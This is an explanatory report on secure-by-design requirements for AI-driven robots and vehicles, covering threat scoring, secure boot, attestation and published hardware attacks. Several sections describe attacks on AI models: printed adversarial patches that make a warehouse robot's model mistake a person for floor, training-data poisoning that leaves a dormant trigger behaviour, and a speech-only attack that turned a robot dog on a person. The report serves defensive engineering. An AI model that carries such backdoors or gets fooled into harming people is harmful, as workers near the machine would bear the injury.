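# Secure-by-design requirements for AI in safety-critical hardware

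## What secure by design means for machines run by AI

Secure by design is an approach to engineering in which the maker treats security as a requirement from the first design decision and takes responsibility for it. The older approach is to sell a finished product and fix its weaknesses as people find them. In office software, those weaknesses mostly lead to lost money and data. But artificial intelligence (AI) now also controls machines that can injure people, such as robots, cars and some medical devices, and a weakness in one of these may injure someone before the maker fixes it.

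A machine has adversarial resilience if it avoids harm and recovers when someone deliberately attacks any part of it, including its AI model. These parts also include a camera lens, a subcontractor's chip, and training data on a server the maker may not own.

### Safety and security

Safety is protection from accidental failure, and security is protection from deliberate attack. Engineers made them two separate disciplines. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of "embodied AI" (AI that senses and acts through a physical body), points out that Chinese has one word for both, *anquan*.

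Safety engineers plan largely for random failures. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, they work out how a machine can fail and give each protective function a safety integrity level, a grade for how reliably it has to work. They rely heavily on redundancy. If two independent sensors each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. This calculation doesn't apply to an attack, because someone with the equipment to blind one sensor can usually blind the other too, and will choose when to do it.

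Security specialists began with computers that many people shared. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined security as the means of controlling who may use or alter a computer and the information in it. This definition doesn't address the physical machinery a computer might control. As long as industrial robots worked behind fences and had no connection to an outside network, security specialists and safety engineers had little need of each other.

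Safety and security now overlap in machines that steer by what they sense. A LiDAR, or laser scanner, measures distance by timing how long pulses of light take to bounce back. An awkward reflection can make it register an object that isn't there, and an attacker with a laser can cause the same error deliberately. Feng and colleagues class such an attack as both a security incident, because someone intended it, and a safety incident, because it may lead to a collision. They think ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, formally recognizes this overlap.

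The two causes still require different evidence. A year without accidents is some evidence of how often stray reflections fool the LiDAR, but it is no evidence about an attacker, who may not have tried yet. An attacker can also repeat a trick that works on one machine against every other machine of the same model.

### The machine from bottom to top

A hypothetical warehouse robot weighs 300 kg, drives at up to 2 metres per second, and navigates with cameras and LiDAR through aisles where people also work. An embedded AI computer controls where it goes, and a separate safety controller can stop it. The maker sends it updates over a wireless link and promises a service life of ten years. At full speed its kinetic energy is ½ × 300 × 2² = 600 joules, roughly that of a 60 kg weight after a fall of one metre. An attacker who can make this robot drive when it should stop could therefore hurt somebody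 without a weapon or explosive.

Feng and colleagues divide machines of this kind into four layers. The bottom one, the physical interaction layer, contains the sensors, motors, power supply, low-level wiring and chips. Firmware, the software inside a component that directly controls its hardware, fits less neatly, but it can go here too because the survey lists secure boot among this layer's defences. In secure boot, each stage of the start-up checks the next stage's digital signature before running it. These checks start from the root of trust, the small piece of hardware and fixed code that every later security check relies on. If an attacker can change it, the later checks are no longer reliable.

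The next layer, system and middleware, contains the real-time operating system, which makes sure urgent tasks finish on time, and the drivers that let software communicate with hardware. It also contains the middleware, which carries messages between programs. A common example is ROS, the Robot Operating System, which is middleware despite its name. In the warehouse robot, the order "drive at 1.5 metres per second" passes through this layer as a short message.

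The AI model operates in the algorithm and decision layer. Software in this layer combines sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings, plans a route and turns the plan into commands. Some makers now use a vision-language-action (VLA) model for much of this, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements. Models that interpret images are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err, such as a pattern printed on a cardboard box.

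The top layer, cloud-edge and data, lies mostly outside the robot. It includes the servers that train the model, the data a fleet of robots sends back, and the update channel. Data poisoning happens in this layer, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, perhaps months later and in one particular situation.

The safety controller is a simple, separately verified unit that can stop or limit the machine whatever the AI commands. In the warehouse robot, it sits between the AI computer and the motors. It therefore belongs to the physical layer, which Feng and colleagues call the last line of defence against physical harm.

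The layers meet at points that an engineer can name. Drivers and signal lines join the hardware to the operating system, message channels join the operating system to the AI, and network links join the AI to the cloud. Trouble travels across these joints. Feng and colleagues trace three examples:

- A laser pulse enters at the LiDAR, the perception software reports an obstacle that does not exist, and the planner orders an emergency stop.
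- A program with no authorisation joins the robot's message network and sends a false speed command. The motors then exceed their safe range, and the AI model plays no part in it.
- A poisoned recording enters the training set and leaves a hidden behaviour in the model, which stays dormant until the camera meets a certain scene.

They offer these as illustrations and say that nobody has yet produced a full classification. But the middle example shows that a maker who protects only the AI model leaves a way to bypass it.

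The machine can be divided in other ways, and the survey does not claim that its four layers are best for every purpose. Many roboticists use a pipeline from perception to planning to control, which describes the flow of a task well but leaves out the cloud and the history of the data. Models of "cyber-physical systems" describe the exchange between the computer and the physical world, but they may not separate the middleware from the learned decisions. The four layers are useful for security because different people usually supply and maintain them, which makes it easier to identify who is responsible for each.

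### Three principles from 1975

Feng and colleagues complain that the makers of embodied AI concentrate on accuracy and cost and treat security as an afterthought. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the alternative half a century earlier in eight design principles for shared computers. Three of them apply to the warehouse robot almost unchanged.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the powers the job requires. For example, a robot may need a program that reports the state of its battery to the maker. That program has to read a voltage and send a message, but it doesn't need to control the motors. If the designer has withheld that power, an attacker who takes over the program can read the voltage and do little else.

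Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. This makes it easier to test and validate, as Smith (2012) explains in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*. For example, a safety controller that compares the measured speed with a limit, and cuts the power when the speed is too high, has few enough states for an engineer to examine them all. Nobody can do that for a neural network with billions of parameters, which is the main argument for keeping the safety controller separate from the network.

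Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system forbids whatever its designer has not expressly allowed. Smith gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which people outside cannot use to enter and people inside may use only in an emergency. A robot that follows the principle accepts a short list of commands from known senders and ignores everything else.

The exit also shows where safety and security can conflict. A designer who applied the principle without thinking might require a password for the stop button, which would prevent a worker without the password from stopping the robot when their foot was under the wheel. For this machine, starting, speeding up and changing the software should need permission, but anyone within reach should be able to stop it. This lets a malicious person stop the robot repeatedly, but in a warehouse that is easier to tolerate than a robot that someone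 in danger can't stop. The same rule may not suit a car on a motorway, where stopping may itself be dangerous.

### The guidance of 2023, and what it leaves out for AI

Good principles did not by themselves change how companies built software. In April 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. Agencies from twelve other countries helped write an expanded version that October. The guidance treats the problem as one of responsibility, in which makers repeatedly ship products with weaknesses and customers install the repairs at their own expense.

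CISA and its partners call a product secure by design if its makers have built it in a way that "reasonably protects" against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. Part of this is being secure by default, which means that the important protections are already on when the customer receives the product, at no extra charge, like the seatbelts in a new car. A warehouse robot that arrives with the same factory password as every other robot of its model is not secure by default, even if its manual explains how to change the password.

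The agencies set out three principles for the maker. It should take ownership of its customers' security outcomes, be radically transparent about weaknesses, and have its senior executives lead the effort. The agencies also caution that a long public record of vulnerabilities may be a sign that a company tests its code properly, so robot buyers who simply count vulnerabilities can end up penalizing the wrong firm.

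The guidance acknowledges that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities, that development may cost more, and that small manufacturers may struggle to do everything on the list. The agencies argue that a small number of root causes produce a large share of vulnerabilities, and that a maker can remove these causes once instead of repeatedly patching the resulting flaws. The word "reasonably" in the definition suits advice, but an inspector who had to pass or fail a particular robot would need a more precise standard.

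The agencies say the three principles apply to all AI systems, though some of the practices may need adjusting. Two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, develop this point in a blog post, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argue that AI is a type of software and that its builders should start with the ordinary software practices they have too often skipped. They concede that this will still leave some problems specific to AI, such as adversarial inputs that make a car misbehave or hide an object from a security camera.

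That concession matters more for the robot than for most software, because the definition of secure by design is based on access. Someone who leans a printed pattern against a warehouse shelf may cause the robot to mistake a person for empty floor without gaining access to any system or changing its software. A maker could meet the definition in full and have no defense against this attack, which is why the adversarial resilience requirement has to name the AI model explicitly.

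Lai and Spring also argue that problems specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure, since an attacker who wants to change a model's output can get the same result by breaking into the computer it runs on. This is surely right for an attacker on the network, and it is a useful warning to a company that spends its whole security budget on the model. It is less convincing for an attacker standing in the aisle, who may have no access to the network, which would make the camera the easiest way in.

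### What remains of the programme in 2026

CISA chose to persuade companies rather than regulate them, mainly through a pledge with seven goals, covering matters such as default passwords and security patches. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is "voluntary and not legally binding". Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, counted more than 250 companies that had signed, including Microsoft. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reports about 300.

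The same article reports that Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had helped lead the initiative, left in April 2025, two years after it began. More than a third of the agency's workforce left that year through layoffs, buyouts and early retirement, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026).

In September 2026, CISA was still arguing for secure by design, which meant removing recurring weaknesses at the source and moving the burden from defenders to software makers (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). The agency's strategy through 2030, published the following month, instead emphasizes rapid detection and response, and the resilience of critical services, over "passive defense" (Coker, 2026, *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*). Detection and response begin once a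 product is in use, long after its maker has made the design decisions.

Lord and Zabierek have taken the work outside government. On 9 November 2026 they launched a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute, to measure the state of software security and change the market forces and policies that shape it. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) write that the defects AI tools are now uncovering have sat in shipping code for years and belong to classes that were familiar two decades ago. A warehouse robot that enters service this winter should still be working in 2036, so attackers will have ten years to find any defects it shipped with, using better tools each year.

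## Working out what an attacker could do to the machine

A robot maker can't protect every part of a machine equally well, so it has to work out which attacks would do the most harm and which are easiest to carry out. The usual procedure is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The best-known version comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Car makers need an assessment of this kind to get type approval under UN Regulation 155. The standard covers only vehicles, but its method of calculating risk works just as well for a warehouse robot.

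### The method step by step

The analyst first lists the assets, meaning the parts, data and powers whose loss or corruption could lead to harm. In the warehouse robot, these include the speed command, the speed limit stored in the safety controller, the AI model, and the accounts on the server that manages the fleet. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, recommend two further lists, one of every secret key and whether several machines share it, and one of every decision that further protections depend on, such as whether to accept an update.

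Next the analyst describes the possible harms without mentioning any attack, for example "the robot drives into a worker". Each harm gets an impact rating of negligible, moderate, major or severe. Breier and Hou warn against raising this rating because an attack technique is clever, since even a brilliant laboratory attack has little impact if the part it targets is unimportant.

An attack path is the sequence of steps that leads from the attacker's starting point to the harm. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) presents these paths as branching diagrams. The analyst adds the difficulties of two steps if the attacker has to complete both, and counts only the easier one if either is enough. A full analysis can get large. A German railway project that used the method produced 21 diagrams with more than 900 nodes.

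The analyst then rates how feasible each attack path is. ISO/SAE 21434 lets the analyst choose the method, but an example in one of its annexes adds up points for five factors, with a higher total meaning a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
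| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. These ratings are not probabilities, so a maker can't use them to estimate how many attacks to expect in a year. They are also sensitive to guesswork. An analyst who thinks an attack will take two months instead of one adds 13 points, which can move the attack from high feasibility to very low.

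Finally, a table combines feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5. As feasibility rises from very low to high, the risk value goes from 1 to 4 for a major impact and from 2 to 5 for a severe one. Breier and Hou say that, in their experience, companies commonly act on values of 3 and above.

### Three attacks on the warehouse robot

In all three attacks below, the robot drives into a worker when it should have stopped. The points are estimates for a hypothetical machine, and another analyst could justify different ones. They don't count the safety controller as a protection, because nobody has tested it yet. Breier and Hou likewise don't count hardware protections in their scoring until there is evidence that they work.

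**Stolen cloud credentials.** An attacker tricks one of the maker's employees into revealing a password, logs in to the fleet server and sends the robot driving orders. With current tools, this might take a proficient attacker (3) up to a week (1). The attacker needs some restricted knowledge of how the server works (3) but only an ordinary laptop (0). The server is always online, but the password works only until somebody notices the theft (1).

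The attacker puts a printed patch on a shelf, and its pattern makes the AI model mistake a person for empty floor. Designing the pattern might require an expert (6), up to a month of work (4) and some restricted knowledge of the model (3). The attacker needs only a computer and a printer (0), but has to get into the warehouse (4).

**Tampering with an opened robot.** A repair contractor opens the robot and connects to its debug port, which engineers use during development to read and change what is on a chip. If the maker has left the port open, a proficient person (3) can do this in less than a day (0) with public information (0) and standard tools (0), but needs a repair visit (4). The total is 7 points, the same as Breier and Hou give a workshop attack through an open port in a car.

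The table rates a collision with one robot as major, meaning a serious injury that the worker would probably survive, and collisions across a whole fleet as severe.

| Attack | Points | Feasibility | Risk, counting one robot | Risk, counting every robot it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 8 | High | 4 | 5 |
| Printed patch | 17 | Medium | 3 | 3 |
| Opened robot | 7 | High | 4 | 4 |

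For one robot, tampering ranks first because it has the same risk value as the stolen password and is slightly easier. But the password also works on every other robot the server manages, so stolen credentials rank first once the analyst counts them all. The patch affects only the robots that pass that shelf, although the same pattern might well work in another warehouse if somebody put it up there.

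The risk from tampering stays at 4 only if nothing extracted from one robot helps an attacker against the others. If every robot contains the same secret key, an attacker can buy a used robot, take as long as they like to extract the key, and then use it against the rest of the fleet. The window of opportunity then adds 0 points instead of 4, which lowers the total to 3 and raises the risk to 5.

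This scale can hide how many people an attack endangers. A 300 kg robot could crush someone against a shelf, and an analyst who expects a death would rate the impact as severe even if the attack affects only one robot. The password and the opened robot would then both score 5 from the start, even though one endangers far more people. Breier and Hou avoid this by recording an attack's reach separately from its impact. If a major or severe harm can spread beyond one machine, they require test results before anyone may claim that the hardware resists the attack.

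The maker can remove the source of each risk, reduce the risk, share it through insurance or a contract, or accept it. To reduce a risk, the maker writes a security goal, which states what must remain true without specifying how to achieve it. For the stolen password, the goal might be that no single account can start robots in more than one warehouse. For the patch, it might be that the robot stops for a person even if the AI model fails to recognize one.

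For the opened robot, the goal might be that nothing an attacker can read from one machine helps to control another. Sometimes the simplest way to reach such a goal is to remove the asset. In Breier and Hou's example, the designers use certificates instead of a secret shared by every car of one type, so each car has to hold only a public key, which is no use to a thief.

### How IEC 62443 security levels differ

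Factories often use another standard, IEC 62443, which covers industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between them. Each zone has a target security level from 1 to 4, depending on the kind of attacker it should withstand.

In *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026), level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources, and level 3 covers sophisticated attacks with moderate resources. Level 4 covers attackers such as states, with sophisticated means, extended resources and high motivation.

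A high number therefore means strong protection in IEC 62443 and serious danger in ISO/SAE 21434. A maker can use the ISO/SAE 21434 risk scores to help choose the IEC 62443 target for each zone. The safety controller might need level 3, while the program that reports the battery's state might need only level 1. The target can also differ among IEC 62443's seven basic requirements. For example, the safety controller needs strong protection against changes to its speed limit, but the limit need not be secret.

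*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) points out that a zone's target security level does not by itself determine a rule, so an engineer still has to decide which messages may pass through each conduit.

The draft European machinery standard prEN 50742 has its own levels, which start from the danger to people. According to *Converging Safety and Security* (2026), the draft standard's level 0 requires no specific security measures, because the equipment is isolated or has no effect on safety. A buyer shouldn't assume that level 3 in one of these standards equals level 3 in the other.

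### Attacks on real machines

Most of what is publicly known about hacking cars and robots comes from researchers who wanted the makers to fix the flaws. In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away, through its entertainment system's mobile data connection. They cut the power to the wheels while a journalist who had agreed to the experiment was driving it on a motorway. They could also disable the brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles because they all had the same flaw.

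In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published flaws in the Bluetooth set-up of several robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots shared a built-in encryption key, so anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of one, and an infected robot could infect others nearby.

In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, described a way to take over Unitree's G1 humanoid over Bluetooth without pairing or a password (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026). In a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference the same month, speech alone made a Unitree robot dog attack a person (Antipov, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, 2026).

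Pwn2Own Automotive is an annual contest that pays researchers for breaking into car equipment and reports the flaws to the manufacturers. In January 2026 it paid $1,047,000 for 76 previously unknown flaws, up from 49 the year before. Most of the targets were chargers and entertainment systems, so the results show how common such flaws are but are weak evidence of whether an attacker could reach the brakes.

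Criminals have mostly used these techniques for theft, for instance by relaying the signal from a car's wireless key, but there are also a few cases of sabotage. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's account to disable more than 100 customers' cars through the dealer's online immobilizer system. This closely resembles the stolen-credentials attack on the warehouse robot. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, October 2026) describes an attack that disrupted refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets.

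Injuries are much rarer. In 2008 a teenager in Łódź, Poland, switched tram points with a modified television remote control, derailing four trams and injuring 12 people. The attack was on the track and involved no AI. As of December 2026 there seems to be no confirmed public case of a criminal injuring someone by hacking a robot or a car. This may be because injuring strangers rarely makes money. If so, the record is less reassuring for a maker whose customers might face extortion or an angry former employee.

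### How AI tools change the scores

If the maker had scored the stolen-credentials attack a few years ago, it might have assumed an expert (6) working for up to a month (4). With the other factors unchanged, the total would have been 14, which is medium feasibility. An AI agent that searches the maker's systems for weaknesses could let a proficient attacker (3) do the same work in a week (1), which gives the total of 8 in the table. The risk to the fleet would rise from 4 to 5 without any change to the robot.

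There is now evidence that attackers' costs are falling. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are combining automated hacking tools, originally built for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools work faster than a human attacker, search exhaustively and cost little to run. The NCSC warns that they can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

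The agency also says that none of the weaknesses are new and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The tools are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, although future versions may be stealthier. Ordinary measures such as a second login check and prompt removal of old accounts should therefore give the robot's maker considerable protection against stolen credentials.

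The NCSC's reassurance covers the attacks it has seen, which hit organizations in several sectors, and it would be hard to justify applying it to a printed patch. The situation is also changing quickly. Only three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

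Publishing an attack can make a score out of date just as suddenly. Breier and Hou consider an attacker who uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a car's computer skip its check on new software. The first person to do this needs months to find the right position and timing for the pulse, so the attack scores 27, which is rated very low feasibility. Someone who owns the car and follows the published procedure can do it within a week, which lowers the score to 11, rated high feasibility. Because vehicles often stay in service for more than a decade, Breier and Hou by default score hardware attacks for someone following a published procedure.

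### Common errors

Analysing only the AI model is a common error. In the warehouse example, the two attacks with the highest risk values do not target the model. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) likewise predicts that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels. The model still belongs in the analysis, but the scores for attacks on it are less certain. Breier and Hou exclude attacks on sensors from their reference values and cite earlier work that concluded that no single number can express the effort of attacking a driving model.

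Another error is to assume that physical access is rare. Two of the three example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 build in this assumption. One rates the feasibility of every physical attack as very low. The other uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws, and multiplies 8.22 by four factors. Physical access sets one factor to 0.20, and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so the score can't exceed 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91, which is below the 1.05 limit for very low. With either method, the opened warehouse robot would have a risk value of 1 instead of 4, and the maker would probably leave the debug port open.

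Many people have physical access to a machine during its life, including cleaners, repairers and second-hand buyers. The owner may also be an attacker. For example, a warehouse manager under pressure might bypass the speed limit to move more goods, putting workers at risk. Breier and Hou examined ten published hardware attacks on car components, and the researchers had physical access to the parts in all ten. Seven of the attacks used a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked the encryption itself. The sample includes only successful attacks, so it can't show how often such attacks fail.

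Some hardware attacks don't even require physical access. Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, can run from software alone.

The third error is to do the analysis once and never revisit it. Breier and Hou would reopen a decision about a hardware attack when the design or the likely attackers change, when the lists of keys and critical decisions grow, or when someone publishes an attack on a component in the machine. The maker can schedule a review for a design change, but it will learn of a new attack only if somebody is watching for one. For the warehouse robot, that means paying someone to watch until 2036, probably long after the engineers who chose its chips have moved on to other products.

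## Building trust into the chip, the firmware and the update process

In the threat analysis, the repair contractor who opened the warehouse robot scored only 7 points because the maker had left the debug port open. Locking that port costs almost nothing, but the contractor could still remove the storage chip, write different software to it and put it back. The maker can't prevent this in a machine that other people own and repair. However, the maker can build the robot to run only software it has signed, and to let the fleet server check which software each robot has loaded.

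### From power-on to the AI model

When the robot starts up, its main processor first runs a short program from read-only memory (ROM), which the chip factory built into the silicon. Nobody can change this code afterwards, either to attack it or to repair it. No earlier code runs that could check it, so the robot's maker has to trust that the chip company wrote it correctly.

Fuses next to the ROM hold a hash of the maker's public key. Fuses are bits that the maker can burn once and never restore. A hash is a short number calculated from a file so that nobody can feasibly find another file with the same number. The key itself sits in ordinary storage. The ROM calculates the key's hash and compares it with the one in the fuses, and a match proves that this is the key the maker chose.

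The ROM then uses the key to check the signature on the first boot loader, which checks the next program, and so on. Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, traced such a chain in the computer that runs a Tesla's entertainment system. It led from the ROM of an AMD processor through several loaders to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and then to the file system containing the programs. As they explain, if a hacker alters a program, the kernel rejects it. If the hacker alters the kernel to skip that check, the loader before it rejects the kernel, and so on down to the ROM, which the hacker can't alter.

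A file system or an AI model may be too large to check in full at every start. Tesla's computer uses a Linux feature that checks each block of data as the computer reads it, and the same method suits model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Suppose the robot's model takes up 8 GiB, or 2,097,152 blocks of 4 KiB. If each hash is 32 bytes long, one block holds 128 hashes. Since 128 × 128 × 128 = 2,097,152, three levels of hashes lead to a single hash at the top, which is the only one the maker signs. The check covers what the computer reads from storage, so it can't catch memory faults after start-up.

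A valid signature on the weights shows where the model came from, but not that it behaves well. If someone poisoned the training data before the maker signed the model, the robot will still load it. The robot will also load a sound model intended for a robot whose cameras are mounted higher, unless the maker signs a list that ties the weights to a robot type, a software version and a set of camera settings.

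Secure boot blocks unapproved software, but it doesn't show the server which approved version is running, so each stage also records the hash of the next program in a protected register, using the rule *new value = hash(old value, hash of next program)*. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a program that starts later can add an entry but can't remove one.

In attestation, the server sends the robot a fresh random number. The robot's security hardware signs this number together with the recorded value, using a private key that no other robot has, and the server compares the recorded value with its list of approved software. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, note that attestation adds network traffic and depends on careful key management. The maker has to decide what a robot may do when the warehouse's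 wireless network is down. It might let the robot finish its current job and return to its dock, but not start a new job.

| Step | What a pass proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| ROM and fuses | The public key is the maker's | Whether the ROM itself has flaws |
| Signature checks | The holder of the private key approved these exact files | Whether the files have flaws or are out of date |
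| Measured log | Which files the computer loaded, and in what order | Whether anything changed later |
| Attestation | This robot's key signed the log just now | Whether someone has altered the sensors or wiring |
| Signed weights | The maker approved this exact model | Whether the model behaves well |

Attestation can also misreport which software is running. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip companies build into larger processors. *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a gap in the version 2.1 ROM between checking new firmware and loading it. An attacker could swap the firmware during that gap, and the attestation would still report the hash of the version that had passed the check. A server that trusted this report would then send jobs to a compromised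 machine. The attacker would already need control of another controller's firmware, and the entry rates the flaw as medium severity.

### How voltage glitching defeated two Tesla computers

Voltage glitching briefly and deliberately disturbs a chip's power supply to make the chip get one step wrong. If that step is checking a key against the fuses, the chip may accept a key it should have rejected. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin did this to two Tesla computers in 2023.

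Werling and colleagues gained full control of the entertainment computer's operating system. They switched on rear seat heaters that Tesla sold as a paid upgrade, and extracted the keys to the owner's encrypted data and the credentials that identify the car to Tesla's servers. To do this, they had to remove the computer and connect electronics to its circuit board. They also had to repeat the glitch at every restart, although they noted that a small added circuit board could do this automatically.

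The weakness is in the processor, so no software update can fix it. But a separate chip, the gateway, stores the car's settings and requires a valid signature to change some of them. Tesla told the researchers that it had added the seat heaters to these protected settings in a 2022 release. On a car with that release, control of the entertainment computer is no longer enough to switch the heaters on.

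In December 2023 the Berlin team presented an attack on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024), they spent several months tuning their equipment before the computer accepted a less protected version of Linux. They then copied some of Tesla's code and video of people driving. *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* reports that they also extracted the unique key the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla. Neither account describes the team taking control of a moving car.

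Keysight, which sells equipment for such tests, was surprised that the chip had no protection against glitching and thought any professional hardware laboratory could easily repeat the attack. The first team needed months, but as with the electromagnetic pulse in the threat analysis, that is a poor guide to how long the next team will take.

Chip designers have several countermeasures. Sensors can reset the chip when its voltage, clock or temperature leaves the normal range. Two processor cores can perform the same calculation and compare the results. The start-up code can make each important comparison twice, with a random pause between them, and record "accepted" as a long pattern of bits so that one flipped bit can't turn a rejection into an acceptance.

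If a glitch defeats a single check once in 1,000 attempts and the attacker can try once a second, success takes 1,000 seconds on average, or about 17 minutes. With two such checks, fully independent of each other, it takes a million seconds, or nearly 12 days. Real checks are never fully independent, because learning to defeat one helps an attacker defeat the other, so the second check adds less delay than this. The robot's maker should also limit what an attacker gains from a successful glitch. If every robot has its own secret keys, and the safety controller accepts a new speed limit only with a signature it checks itself, the attacker gains control of one AI computer and little else.

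### Choosing the security chip

The AMD processor in the Tesla both checked the start-up software and stored the car's secret keys, so the same glitch gave access to both. A separate security chip would have given the keys their own defences. However, it adds cost, and an attacker who has opened the machine can read the traffic between the two chips unless the designers encrypt it. The main processor also still needs either its own ROM check or a way for the security chip to stop it from starting until the security chip has checked the software.

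Fraunhofer IIS's *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant* presents a German security chip that companies can buy as a separate part or build into a larger processor. For the warehouse robot, it makes sense to use the main processor's built-in secure boot and keep the robot's identity key in a separate chip.

Another choice is between closed designs, which only the supplier and perhaps a test laboratory can read, and open ones, which outsiders can study in detail. The best-known open design is OpenTitan. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), it took seven years to develop, and Chromebooks now on sale contain an OpenTitan chip made by Nuvoton. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* reports tests on the production chip, including side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from signals such as a chip's power use.

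Publishing a design lets a buyer check the supplier's claims. It didn't prevent the flaw in Caliptra, and it can't prove that the factory followed the design. A robot maker will probably choose an AI computer for its speed and get whatever root of trust comes with it, so the maker needs to ask about the security design before committing to a processor.

The maker also has to decide where each robot's secret key comes from. Makers usually store it in fuses or other permanent memory, where a well-equipped attacker may be able to read it even with the power off. A physically unclonable function (PUF) instead derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. In the common SRAM version, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the pattern is different in every chip.

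*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) describes physically unclonable functions (PUFs) as promising for large fleets of AI devices, but warns that the pattern drifts with heat, voltage and age. If each of a key's 256 bits has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of reading the whole key correctly is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%. The chip therefore needs error correction with enough margin for ten years of ageing. A PUF also doesn't prevent a glitch in the signature check, so a well-protected stored key may be the simpler choice for this robot.

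### Protect, detect and recover

With secure boot alone, an attacker who corrupts one file can keep the robot from starting until somebody goes to repair it. NIST, the US standards agency, addressed this problem in its 2018 guidelines on firmware resilience, SP 800-193. Under these guidelines, a device should protect its firmware and critical settings by allowing changes only through an authenticated process, detect unauthorized changes, and recover by restoring a trusted version.

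In the warehouse robot, recovery requires a small program in a part of storage that the main software can't write to. If every normal start fails, the ROM runs this program, which only fetches and checks a signed update. The motors stay off throughout. The program should be small because it will get old, and every function in it is a possible flaw. According to the CHIPS Alliance, the consortium that develops Caliptra, version 2.1 offers an alternative called streaming boot, which lets the chip receive replacement firmware from elsewhere in the machine instead of depending on damaged storage.

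Critical settings need the same protection as firmware. If an attacker changes a robot's maximum speed from 2 to 4 metres per second, every program will still have a valid signature, but the robot's kinetic energy at full speed will quadruple.

### Updates that can't go backwards or stop halfway

The update channel reaches every robot at once, which makes it the most valuable target in the fleet. Sen and Dasgupta warn that a compromised update server can spread malicious code widely. The maker can prevent this by keeping the signing key off the server, in hardware that requires two employees to approve each release. An attacker who takes over the server can still withhold updates but can't forge them. To expose withheld updates, the maker can sign a short dated statement every week that names the newest version, so that a robot can report when it hasn't received a recent statement.

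A signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the signed software, so an attacker can install an old signed version that has the flaw. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* describes 11 old PC boot loaders that still have valid Microsoft signatures and let attackers bypass secure boot through flaws up to a decade old. A rollback counter made of fuses prevents this. Each release contains a security version number, and the ROM rejects any release whose number is lower than the count of burned fuses. The robot should burn the next fuse only after the new version has run well for a while, because afterwards it can't return to the old one.

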